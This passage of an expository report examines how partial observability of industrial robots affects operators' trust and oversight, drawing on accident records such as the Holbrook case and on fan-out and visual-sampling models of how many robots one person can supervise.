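# Partial observability of robot actions in shared manufacturing: effects on operators' trust and oversight

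## Shared manufacturing and what the operator can see

In shared manufacturing, people and robots work in the same space or on the same product, whether side by side, in turn or together. A person in such a factory usually sees only part of what the robots do. One machine may be behind her and another inside a fenced cell, and even the robot next to her runs on commands and sensor readings that cannot be seen by watching it. Partial observability means that the operator receives only some of the information about what a robot did, is doing or will do. The operator is the person answerable for a robot's work during a shift. She has to decide when to check the robot, leave it alone or stop it, using only the information that reaches her.

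The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the standard yearly count of industrial robots. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the worldwide stock reached 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. China installed 354,000 of them (59%), the United States almost 38,500 and Japan 36,219. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

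It is hard to say how many of these machines share work with people. IFR (2026) counts only reprogrammable manipulators with three or more axes as industrial robots, which in practice usually means arms. The 5 million excludes the driverless vehicles that carry parts around a plant, because IFR's *Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) classes them as service robots. The same paper reports that collaborative robots, or "cobots", which manufacturers design to work alongside people, made up about 18,000 of the more than 373,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2019, or 4.8%. That share is old and leaves out conventional arms that slow down or stop when sensors detect a person in their workspace. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, cites the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, in which 10% of respondents in industry reported using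 cobots at their workplace.

### Coexistence, cooperation and collaboration

Researchers commonly sort shared work into three forms by how closely the person's and the robot's tasks depend on each other. In coexistence, people and robots share a space but not a task. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) gives the example of robots that transport goods through a warehouse while people do the packing. In cooperation, they pursue the same goal through separate tasks. EU-OSHA gives the example of a pick-and-place robot that prepares parts for an assembly worker. In collaboration, they work on the same job at the same time and depend on each other's actions. *A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction* (Onnasch and Roesler, 2020) describes an industrial robot that holds and turns a heavy workpiece while a person works on it.

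*Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021) warns that definitions of these terms are neither precise nor uniform. IFR's *What Are Cobots?* applies "cooperation" to simultaneous actions on a shared task, which many researchers would call collaboration. In *A Collaborative Robot-Assisted Manufacturing Assembly Process* (2024), by contrast, cooperation means that the person and the robot share a workspace but act one after the other. *Redefining End-of-Life* (2026), which covers disassembly of used electronics, distinguishes taking turns from working in parallel, such as when a person and a robot undo screws on the same desktop computer at the same time. Anyone comparing studies should therefore check who works on what, and when, before relying on the label.

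Timing also affects what a person can observe. A packer has little reason to watch a transport robot until it comes near. An assembly worker who receives parts from a robot sees the result of its action, often after the action is over. Someone working on a part that a robot is holding can see and perhaps feel the robot move, but she mostly watches her own hands. In 2020 IFR found that in the most common collaborative applications, the worker and the robot worked side by side and completed tasks in sequence. EU-OSHA still describes most current applications as side-by-side work on independent or sequential tasks. People doing this kind of work therefore probably judge a robot more by the results of its actions than by its movements.

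### Four positions from which people watch robots

What a person can observe also depends on her job. An early classification came from Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*. As Onnasch and Roesler summarise it, a person may be a robot's supervisor, operator, mechanic or team partner, or a bystander who merely shares its space. Four positions cover most of what happens in a factory:

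- A co-worker stands beside the robot and has a task of her own. She sees and hears its movements directly, when she looks up, but has little access to what its software is doing.
- A line operator runs several machines from a console on the factory floor. She has counts, status messages and alarms for all of them and a direct view of some.
- A remote supervisor sits in a control room and depends entirely on what cameras and software transmit. She may have more data than the co-worker and still miss a smell of burning or an odd noise.
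- A maintenance technician opens the machine, connects to its controller and reads its fault history. She can find out more about its internal condition than anyone else, though often only after production has stopped.

Onnasch and Roesler leave the mechanic out of their scheme because they see repair as something a person does to a robot, not an interaction with it. That is reasonable for a classification of teamwork, but it makes the scheme less useful for studying who can see what, because it omits the one person whose job is to look inside the robot.

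"Operator" also has a narrower meaning in this literature: someone who controls the robot directly. In the wider sense, an operator is the person answerable for the robot's work. She may be a co-worker, a line operator or a remote supervisor, and she can change roles several times in an hour. Someone absorbed in work with one robot may be a bystander to another passing behind her. Onnasch and Roesler point out that even a bystander needs some mental picture of the robot and its actions to avoid a collision.

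### A formal definition of partial observability

A little notation makes the idea exact. Let *s* be the state of the robot: the position of its joints, but also its operating mode, the next command in its queue and any sensor condition it is waiting for. Let *a* be the action it takes, which may be to stand still. The operator does not receive *s* or *a*. She receives an observation *o*, such as a glimpse of movement, a sound or a line on a screen. The expression

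O(o | s, a)

stands for the probability that she receives observation *o* when the robot is in state *s* and takes action *a*. (The vertical bar means "given".) It is a probability because the same event does not always look the same: a colleague may be standing in the way, or a reflection may wash out the screen.

Under partial observability, at least one observation is compatible with two or more combinations of state and action, so the operator cannot always tell from what she sees what the robot is doing. The robot's hidden state consists of the facts that help determine its next action but cannot be seen from outside.

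The notation comes from the partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions without full knowledge of the situation. In the textbook version one agent both acts and observes, but here the robot acts and the operator observes, so she may be uncertain about the action as well as the state. O also depends on the operator's position as much as on the robot. If she walks from the bench to the control room, her observations of the robot change even though it carries on as before.

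Take a robot arm that is standing still. It may be off, or it may have power and be waiting for a signal from a conveyor. To a person beside it, both states look the same:

O(still | off, no movement) = O(still | waiting, no movement) = 1

Suppose that in an operator's experience, nine out of ten motionless arms are waiting and one is off. When she sees that an arm is still, the chance that it is off remains 10%, because it would be still in either case. Watching it for another minute will not help her tell which unless something changes.

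Now add a power lamp, with figures chosen only for illustration. The lamp is always dark when the arm is off, and because of faults it is also dark 2% of the time when the arm is waiting. If the operator sees a dark lamp, the probability that the arm is off becomes

0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.85

She now has good evidence, but there is still a 15% chance that the arm has power and could move.

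A common safety arrangement creates this ambiguity. In what EU-OSHA calls a monitored standstill, the robot stops when a person enters the shared workspace, for example to fit a workpiece. The control system halts the motion and leaves the power on. An onlooker sees a motionless machine, but it can resume its task once the person leaves.

The robot also has a limited view of the operator, which is a separate problem from her limited view of the robot. The robot's scanners, cameras or radar may fail to detect her or misjudge her distance, even while she can see clearly what it is doing. Better sensors help the robot detect her but do not by themselves give her more information. The two problems overlap because the robot's internal state includes whether its scanner has registered her, and she often cannot observe this.

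### Trust, reliance and oversight

An operator who cannot watch a robot all the time has to depend on it between checks. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. For a factory robot, trust is the operator's expectation that the robot will do its task properly when she depends on it. Reliance is acting on that expectation, for instance by leaving the robot unchecked for ten minutes.

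Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, regardless of whether one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See describe this as the most widely used definition at the time. It fits partial observability rather well, but Lee and See object that an intention or an action can have causes other than trust. Researchers who equated behaviour with trust would misjudge an operator who leaves a robot alone because she is too busy to look at it, or one who trusts an automatic function but never uses it because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

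Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the machine's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Overtrust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on the machine when it does not merit reliance. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefit.

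Calibration can also be described more finely, by the resolution and specificity of trust. Trust has good resolution if it changes appreciably when the machine's capability changes. It has high specificity if the operator distinguishes between the machine's functions. For example, she may rightly trust an arm to put a screw in the correct hole but doubt whether it can detect a stripped thread.

Lee and See observe that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". An operator therefore most needs trust for the parts of the robot's work she can see least, where she also has the least evidence for calibrating it.

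Oversight, by contrast, is the ability to notice that a robot is going wrong, understand what is happening and change the outcome in time. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for perceiving a situation, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Suppose a robot sets a carton crookedly on a pallet. The operator may fail to notice the tilt, may notice it but attribute it to the camera angle, or may understand the problem but reach the stop button after the stack has fallen.

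EU-OSHA's guidance calls for an emergency stop at every collaborative workplace and says the operator must be able to halt the robot with a single action. She has to notice a problem to know to use the emergency stop. Factories also use safety functions that work without human judgement, such as an automatic stop when a scanner detects somebody too close. These can protect her from a collision even if she notices nothing, but a scanner that measures her distance from the arm will not detect a loose screw.

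### One operator and three robots

This example workplace and its figures are invented. One operator assembles products by hand at a bench and is responsible for three robots. A screwdriving arm beside her finishes a part every 30 seconds and gets 95% of them right. The finished parts go straight to the next station, so she examines one only if she chooses to. A mobile robot brings parts to the bench from behind her. A palletising arm, which stacks finished goods for shipping, works in a fenced cell elsewhere in the hall. She sees it only on a screen that shows a camera picture and a short status message.

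| Robot | What she can observe | What she cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Screwdriving arm | Its movements when she looks up; the sound of the driver; the outside of a finished part | How tight each screw is; a damaged thread under a screw head; the next command in the queue |
| Mobile robot | Its arrival; its approach, if she turns round or hears it; the parts it delivers | Its position and speed while her back is turned; its next destination; whether its scanner has registered her |
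| Palletising arm | Whatever the camera picture and the status message include | The far side of the stack; sounds from the cell; whether the picture has frozen while the arm is at rest |

The screwdriving arm gets 95% of parts right and averages six faulty parts an hour. If the operator's trust in the arm is calibrated, she expects about one bad part in twenty. She could spot a missing screw by picking up the part and looking. But a screw that is in place but too loose looks the same to her as a good one, just as the waiting arm looked the same as the arm that was off. To detect the loose screw, she would need a torque reading or a test with a screwdriver.

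She has no such percentage for the other two robots. She has to base what she expects of the mobile robot on whether its deliveries arrived on time, and what she expects of the palletising arm on a picture taken from one angle.

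## How robot actions go unseen, and what accident records show

An operator can miss a robot's action because something blocks her view, the movement is too quick, or she is looking at her own work. Even when she watches the robot closely, she may not know what it will do next, because that depends on state she cannot see. Factories usually try to fill these gaps with cameras that show her distant areas or with signals that indicate the robot's status. Each helps with only some of these causes.

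Several of the cases below come from the *Technical Manual* (2021) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which is separate from EU-OSHA. Others come from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, by Layne (2023) of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research institute for workplace safety. Accident reports usually describe where a person stood and what the robot did, but seldom what the person saw, so matching a case to a cause takes some inference.

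### Blocked views and work in another cell

A robot's own body can hide part of its movement. In a death that NIOSH reported in 1984, summarised on OSHA's *Robotics* page, a worker entered a robot's working range to do maintenance, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. According to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, he had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. Someone watching the gripper, where the work happens, can easily miss the rear of the arm swinging the other way, though neither account establishes where the worker was looking.

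In another case in the *Technical Manual*, a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker. OSHA lists one possible cause as the lack of fixed positions for the task, which left the worker standing where visibility was poor. A camera or mirror on the far side can restore a blocked view if the person looks at it. It helps the operator at the bench less, because her mobile robot comes up from behind and she would have to watch a screen all day to notice each arrival. A sound from the approaching robot would suit her better.

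Walls between cells hide more, and they don't always keep the robots apart. OSHA warns that one robot's reach may overlap another's, so a robot can hit a worker who is busy with the one next to it. Distance also delays the discovery of accidents. Layne recounts the first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, where an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and carried on with its task for 30 minutes before anyone found the victim. A camera on that area could have shown a colleague what had happened, but a status light would not have helped, because the robot was still running.

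### Fast movements and small defects

Robots can make fast and powerful movements through a space much larger than their base. OSHA recommends limiting a robot to 250 millimetres per second while a person programs it from within its reach. At that speed, an arm travels 5 centimetres in a fifth of a second, about the length of a blink. At 2 metres per second, an assumed speed for automatic operation, it travels 40 centimetres in the same time. A live camera shows the movement at full speed. An operator can replay a recording slowly to see what happened, but only afterwards.

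Some defects are too small to notice at a normal working distance. On a welding line in Michigan, a metal part shifted four millimetres in its holder and caused a false sensor reading, with consequences described below. A close-up camera could show a shift of that size, but not the loose screw in the example workplace. If the screwdriving arm records the torque on each screw, however, a status signal can pass that reading to the operator.

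### Attention on another task

Layne describes a worker who was on top of a robot at an injection moulding machine, looking for recently used maintenance tools, when the machine started its automatic cycle. The worker was close enough to observe the robot but was presumably focused on the tools.

According to OSHA, the most common problem behind human error with robots is over-familiarity, which leads people who know an application well to put themselves in dangerous positions while programming or repairing it. Time pressure makes this worse, because workers hurrying to restart production can fail to notice where their colleagues are. An operator assembling a product by hand needs a signal that interrupts her, but rarely enough that she keeps responding to it. More cameras or lamps won't solve the problem, because each gives her one more thing to look at.

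### Hidden state

One accident in the *Technical Manual* shows how a robot in full view can still surprise someone. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot system was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent its signal, the robot resumed its programmed path, and the arm struck the worker. The robot had been waiting for that signal, but to an onlooker it was just standing still.

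Layne mentions two similar deaths. In one, somebody accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the victim. In the other, a laser-guided forklift reactivated and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it.

A robot's software also has state that workers can't see. OSHA points out that one robot program can call another that uses a different speed or different position limits, and that some programmed movements happen so rarely that workers don't expect them. Even someone who has worked beside a robot for months may not have seen all of its movements.

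A camera doesn't help with this problem because a waiting robot looks the same as an idle one. A status signal can solve it if the message is specific enough. The service worker would have known what was about to happen from the message "Waiting for light beam, will restart when clear", but not from an amber lamp that means "stopped". The signal must also be readable from where the person is working, which may be at the back of the machine.

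### Learned controllers

A technician can at least open a written program and find the robot's next step, but a learned controller contains no list of steps. It calculates each movement from sensor readings, using numerical settings from training, and a person can inspect all of these settings and still be unable to tell what the robot will do.

In an invented but typical factory job, an arm with a learned controller picks mixed parts out of a bin. A camera over the bin shows the operator the same pile that the robot's camera records, but not which part the arm will pick. If the controller selects a part before the arm moves, a screen can mark that part for her. This status signal only partly solves the problem, because the pile shifts after each pick and the controller recalculates, so she gets at most one move of warning.

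There is little accident evidence on this cause. OSHA notes that artificial intelligence allows robots to change their programming in response to sensor readings, and that such advances can bring new hazards, but it gives no examples. Layne judged that most of the deaths in his study involved traditional industrial robots. For now, the concern is based on how learned controllers work, and the best-documented fatal accident involving a hidden state happened on an ordinary programmed line.

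### The death of Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia Main, a car parts plant in Ionia, Michigan. She died on 7 July 2015 on a line that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Prodomax, a Canadian company, had designed, built and installed the line. The details come mainly from a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al.* (2021).

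The line had six enclosed zones separated by retractable walls, which were partly lowered during production so that parts could pass. A robot in zone 130 placed hitches in two fixtures, or holders, in zone 140. The robots in zone 140 welded the hitches, and a robot from zone 150 then reached in and took them away to cool.

Anyone who needed to enter a zone had to press a button outside its door and wait for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls around it, while the other zones kept running. The person then had to lock the door open.

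Both sides in the lawsuit agreed on what most likely happened. The zone 150 robot reached into zone 140 for a misaligned hitch, could not remove it, and stopped with its arm across the lowered wall. Holbrook powered down zone 150 and went in. To steer the arm free with its handheld control, she had to get into zone 140. The procedure required her to leave zone 150 and request entry at the door of zone 140. Instead, for unknown reasons, she climbed over the lowered wall, so zone 140 still had power and the wall between it and zone 130 stayed down.

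The next events are less certain. After Holbrook moved the arm out of the way, the sensors in zone 140 apparently wrongly registered the fixtures as empty. The zone 130 robot came in with another hitch and crushed her head against the one already in place. The welding robots then started work on the new hitch and burned her face. A co-worker found her shortly afterwards.

The zone 130 robot would not try to load a fixture unless the sensors registered it as empty. But the sensors could register a full fixture as empty if the hitch had shifted by four millimetres or was merely rocking. In the notation of the first section, with the zone 130 robot still at rest:

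O(hitch in fixture | sensor reads "full", no movement) = O(hitch in fixture | sensor reads "empty", no movement) = 1

A person in zone 140 would see a hitch in the fixture in both cases, but the robot enters only in the second. The ruling doesn't establish what Holbrook saw or knew. An experienced technician may have known that the sensors were touchy, but Holbrook could not have told the sensor's state by looking at the fixture.

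A camera in zone 130 would have shown Holbrook a motionless robot until it began to move. A small display at the fixture might have helped more, since the word "empty" beside a visible hitch would have exposed the error. This is an inference that the court did not consider. Hidden state was only part of the cause. If she had used the door of zone 140, the raised wall would have kept the robot out regardless of the sensor readings.

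#### The allegations and the court's account

Holbrook's husband, William, sued in March 2017. As Courthouse News reported in *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death*, he alleged that the robot "should have never entered section 140" and should never have tried to load a full fixture. He blamed a failure of one or more safety systems. The article described the robot as malfunctioning. On the day of the 2021 ruling, the legal news service Law360 still called it "faulty" on its page for *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*.

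The first allegation looks weak because, by the court's account, the robot normally entered zone 140 to load hitches, and nobody had activated the procedure that would have kept it out. The second is better supported, because a full fixture apparently did produce a false "empty" reading.

In a commentary on the case, the lawyers Alexander and Stegmaier describe the robot as "performing as programmed". The phrase is theirs, not the court's. It is fair if it means that the robot was programmed to load a fixture when the sensors registered it as empty, but it should not be taken to mean that all the equipment was working properly. They also write that Holbrook took none of the required entry steps, but omit that she had powered down zone 150.

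#### The fine, the new program and the lawsuit

State regulators proposed fining her employer $7,000, according to CBS News in *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*. Inspectors said a lockout device, which keeps a machine from running while someone is inside, could have halted the robots when she entered. The company had two weeks to appeal.

Ventra stopped paying workers' compensation to William Holbrook in April 2016, saying his wife had been acting outside the scope of her employment. He filed a complaint, and the company settled for $125,000, according to an earlier ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan in 2020. The settlement covered only workers' compensation and did not end the lawsuit.

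The line was reprogrammed within hours of the death so that opening any one door shut down zones 130, 140 and 150 together. If that rule had applied on 7 July, opening the door Holbrook used to enter zone 150 would also have stopped the robot that killed her, even if she had known no more about the sensors. However, a small repair in one zone now halts the other two.

In 2021 Judge Hala Jarbou held that the programming was part of the line's design, so William Holbrook could challenge it only under Michigan's product liability law, not as ordinary negligence. She dismissed the claims against Flex-N-Gate, the company that ordered the line. But she rejected Prodomax's defence that nobody could have foreseen a worker climbing the wall. One purpose of the wall was to stop people from crossing between zones, and when lowered it stood only 37 inches (94 centimetres) above a platform in zone 150.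 She did not decide whether the design was defective, so the product liability claims against Prodomax remained open.

### How often robots injure workers

Layne searched for robot-related deaths in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, investigation reports, news stories and other documents. Because the census had no separate code for robots, he searched the written descriptions for terms such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

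He found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year. Stationary robots accounted for 34 and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases (78%), the description mentioned direct contact with a robot that was moving under its own power. Maintenance was under way in at least 24 cases (59%). Seventeen of those descriptions specified the maintenance task, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In these jobs, a person approaches a stopped robot, often without yet knowing why it stopped. OSHA cites older studies from Sweden and Japan that also found many robot accidents outside normal operation, during installation, programming, testing and repair.

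Less severe injuries are more numerous. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) identified 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022 in OSHA's severe injury reports. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, most often an amputated finger or a broken bone in the head or torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken bones in the legs and feet. The paper calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

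*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and has the largest collection. It started with 2,399 claims that matched its keywords, and 1,076 remained after three reviewers independently read every claim. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. Only 58% of the injuries came from contact with objects or equipment. Another 21% came from overexertion and similar strains, such as lifting parts to load a robot, and 11% from slips, trips and falls. A "robot-related" claim therefore need not involve a robot that did anything unexpected, and in 19% of claims the robot had no power.

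Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the claims as collaborative, a category that covers applications such as assembly, material handling and welding. Cobots made up less than 5% of new industrial robots as late as 2019, so the category must include many conventional arms, and the 76% should not be read as a finding about cobots.

Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards and technology may have contributed, which is plausible. But they lacked reliable employee counts, so they could not calculate injury rates, and their data exclude most of the very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Injury counts from other countries are hard to compare with these. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them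 in manufacturing.

### What accident records leave out

All three US studies depend on short descriptions written for other purposes. Claims Journal (2019) quoted NIOSH on the lack of standard codes for robot injuries, which makes their frequency hard to establish. Layne believes that his keyword search missed some deaths. The share of deaths recorded as involving maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of his study period to 73% in the second, but he warns against reading this as a trend because the later descriptions were more detailed.

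Each Ohio claim file has a narrative of only one to three sentences. In 55% of claims, reviewers could not tell whether the robot had been in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether it had power. Sanders, Şener and Chen likewise ask for more structured and detailed narratives.

Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues coded what the injured person could see, which limits what anyone can conclude from the 78% of deaths in which a moving robot made contact with the victim. Some of those people may have thought the robot was off, while others may have seen it coming but had no time or room to get away. The figure is consistent with hidden state being a common cause of death, but it does not distinguish hidden state from a blocked view, a distraction or the robot's speed. A large share of the deaths happened during maintenance, but the risk per hour of maintenance is unknown because nobody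 counted the hours people spent on it.

These records also include only events that injured someone. If Holbrook had stepped clear in time, none of them would have included the false sensor reading or the robot's movement. They leave out faulty products too. In the example workplace, the screwdriving arm makes 48 bad parts in an eight-hour shift, and the operator has to inspect the parts herself to find them while two other robots need her attention.

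## How often one operator can check several robots

An operator who assembles products by hand can only glance at her robots now and then. Suppose she looks at the palletising arm's screen once every 60 seconds, and a carton jams in the gripper for 10 seconds before the arm works it loose. She sees the jam only if it starts less than 10 seconds before she looks, so on average she catches one such jam in six.

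More generally, if brief looks come T seconds apart and a fault is visible for d seconds, with d shorter than T, the probability that she catches it is

P = d/T

If the carton stays stuck, she will find it at her next look. The jam can happen at any time between looks, so she finds it after T/2 on average, which is 30 seconds here, and after 60 seconds at most.

These results hold only if jams start independently of when she looks and she recognises a jam whenever she sees one. If she recognises only half of them, she catches one brief jam in twelve. If the gaps between her looks alternate between 20 and 100 seconds, she still looks once a minute on average and catches one brief jam in six. But a lasting jam is more likely to start in a long gap, so her average delay in noticing one rises from 30 seconds to 43.

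The operator would have to look at a robot every 10 seconds to catch every 10-second jam. If each look takes 2 seconds, checking one robot takes a fifth of her time and checking all three takes three-fifths. If she picks up one in ten of the parts from the screwdriving arm, she will handle about five of the 48 bad parts in a shift, and she will recognise only those with a visible defect.

### How people divide their looks

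*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) traces the idea of treating watching as sampling to John Senders in the 1960s. Senders borrowed a theorem from signal processing that reconstructing a signal with frequencies up to W hertz requires at least 2W samples a second. To track a dial whose pointer moves at frequencies up to 0.5 hertz (one swing back and forth every two seconds), an operator must therefore look at it at least once a second.

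Senders tested this on five students, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, close to the theory. In later experiments with six dials, the rate was 0.18 + 0.61W. People looked at the fastest dial, at 0.48 hertz, about 0.47 times a second when the theorem required 0.96, and at the slowest, at 0.03 hertz, 0.20 times a second when 0.06 would have been enough. They may have forgotten what the slow dials had shown and gone back to check.

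Senders could not record the pointers and the eye movements together, so he could not tell whether people looked at regular intervals or responded to what they saw. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and modern eye-tracking equipment. The probability of looking at a dial depended on its pointer's angle and speed at that moment, which a regular schedule would not produce. An operator who checks robots this way will do better than d/T when trouble builds up gradually, such as when a stack leans a little more with each carton, but not when a robot jams without warning.

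The operator also has to be able to see the warning. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) reports a follow-up experiment in which 33 students could see only a small circle around the point where they were looking. Without peripheral vision, they no longer divided their attention effectively among the dials. An operator at the bench similarly can't see the mobile robot behind her, and probably can't see the palletiser's screen if it is out of her line of sight. But the students had nothing else to do, and each video lasted only a minute, so the experiment can't show how people divide their attention over a working shift.

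How often an operator should check a robot depends on how serious its faults are as well as how often they occur. Eisma and colleagues describe a model by Carbonell in which looking at one instrument delays looking at the others, and the best one to look at next is the one with the highest risk. Risk combines the severity of a missed fault with its probability, which grows with the time since the last look. By that rule, the mobile robot may need more checks than the palletiser even if it fails less often, because a collision is more serious than a crooked carton. Operators also tend to look less often at a robot they trust.

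### Neglect time and fan-out

Operators must also help some of the robots they check. The number of robots one person can manage, called fan-out, depends on neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its work falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she needs to bring its work back to that level.

Suppose each robot runs acceptably for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. After she has dealt with the first robot, she has 180 seconds before it needs her again, enough to help 180/30 = 6 others. With the first robot included, she can manage seven:

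fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 180/30 + 1 = 7

Her schedule is then completely full, since seven interactions of 30 seconds take 210 seconds, exactly one cycle of 180 + 30.

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gives an equivalent formula, in which fan-out is one divided by a robot's "attention demand", the share of a person's time that the robot takes up. Here that share is 30/210, or one-seventh. If all three of the operator's robots in the example workplace had these times, they would take up 43% of her shift and leave 57% for assembly.

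The original equation is slightly different. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot works effectively after a command, and it equals NT plus whatever part of IT the robot also spends working. If O stands for that part as a fraction of IT, their equation becomes

fan-out = NT/IT + O

This matches the usual formula only when O is 1, as with a car that keeps moving while someone steers it. Olsen and Wood describe a manufacturing robot as having an O of 0, because it does nothing while someone sets it up. With that value, the answer in the example drops from seven to six. The operator can still look after seven robots in rotation, but only six work at any moment because one is always standing still while she attends to it.

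Olsen and Wood tested the equation with races in which groups of eight people steered simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and fan-out was the average number active. The "simple" robots stopped at any obstacle, the "bounce" robots bounced off and tried to continue, and the "plan" robots worked out a route around nearby obstacles.

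| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 |

In the same maze, people kept 3.5 to 5 times as many plan robots active as simple ones. The easier maze made less difference, raising fan-out by 14% for the bounce robots, 26% for the simple ones and 78% for the plan ones. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) cites the fan-out model as suggesting that an operator can reasonably monitor up to three robots. The equation gives no general limit, and any number taken from it applies only to the robots and task for which it was calculated.

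A high fan-out isn't always good for production either. In Olsen and Wood's tests with bounce robots, people kept 4.44 robots active at speed 3, compared with 1.62 at speed 15. Multiplying the number of active robots by their speed gives 13 for the slow robots and 24 for the fast ones, so the fast robots covered more ground even though fewer were active. A factory could raise its fan-out by slowing its robots and end up with less output.

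Olsen and Wood also found that interaction time is not really fixed. It includes deciding which robot needs help and remembering what that robot was doing, and both probably take longer with more robots. Someone who measures interaction time with one robot and uses it to plan for seven will overestimate how many robots one operator can handle.

### Waiting time

The basic formula leaves no time between the moment a robot needs help and the moment the operator starts to help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time (WT):

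fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each robot waits 30 seconds, the operator in the example can manage 180/(30 + 30) + 1 = 4 robots instead of seven. A lasting fault waits an average of 30 seconds if she looks once a minute. Looking every 10 seconds would cut the average wait to 5 seconds and raise the result to about six robots, but the formula doesn't subtract the time spent on the extra looks.

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in an experiment with 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones on a military mission. Each participant had one of four types of computer support, ranging from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

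Most of the waiting happened because people had not noticed that a drone needed them, which accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones that waited while the person dealt with another. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, estimated capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the type of support. The most automated system had the smallest drop. The fall from seven robots to four in the example is 43%, which is within this range.

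Those percentages describe a calculated limit, which Cummings and Mitchell present as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control. Every participant had four drones throughout, so nobody tested whether people could handle the number that the formula gave. The differences between types of support are also uncertain, because only three people used each type.

Adding all waiting time to the denominator counts some of it twice, which makes the estimate too low. When a robot waits because the operator is busy with another one, the formula has already counted that time as interaction with the other robot. The correction makes more sense for unnoticed faults, which Cummings and Mitchell recorded only when the operator was not doing any other task. These faults caused most of the waiting, so the main conclusion still holds, but a factory where robots mostly queue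 for help would need a different calculation.

A fixed WT can also make the estimate too high. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that waits due to inattention were longer when operators were busier. If four robots keep the operator so busy that the average wait grows from 30 seconds to 60, the formula gives 180/90 + 1 = 3, one fewer than she already has. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Seven robots would keep the operator busy all the time, and 70% of seven is 4.9, which again suggests a limit of four, without any assumption about waiting.

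### Interruptions

Most operators do other work besides watching robots. *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tested how interruptions from other work affect monitoring. The 39 participants watched video from either four or nine mobile robots and reported any that stopped, circled on the spot or turned from side to side without moving forward. Each fault lasted at least 20 seconds, and the average was 30 seconds.

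Each participant did the task in three two-minute rounds. One round had no interruptions. In another, they had to answer questions about a possibly faulty robot when notified, and in the third they had to copy out a short message to a colleague. The notifications came after 15 to 40 seconds of monitoring.

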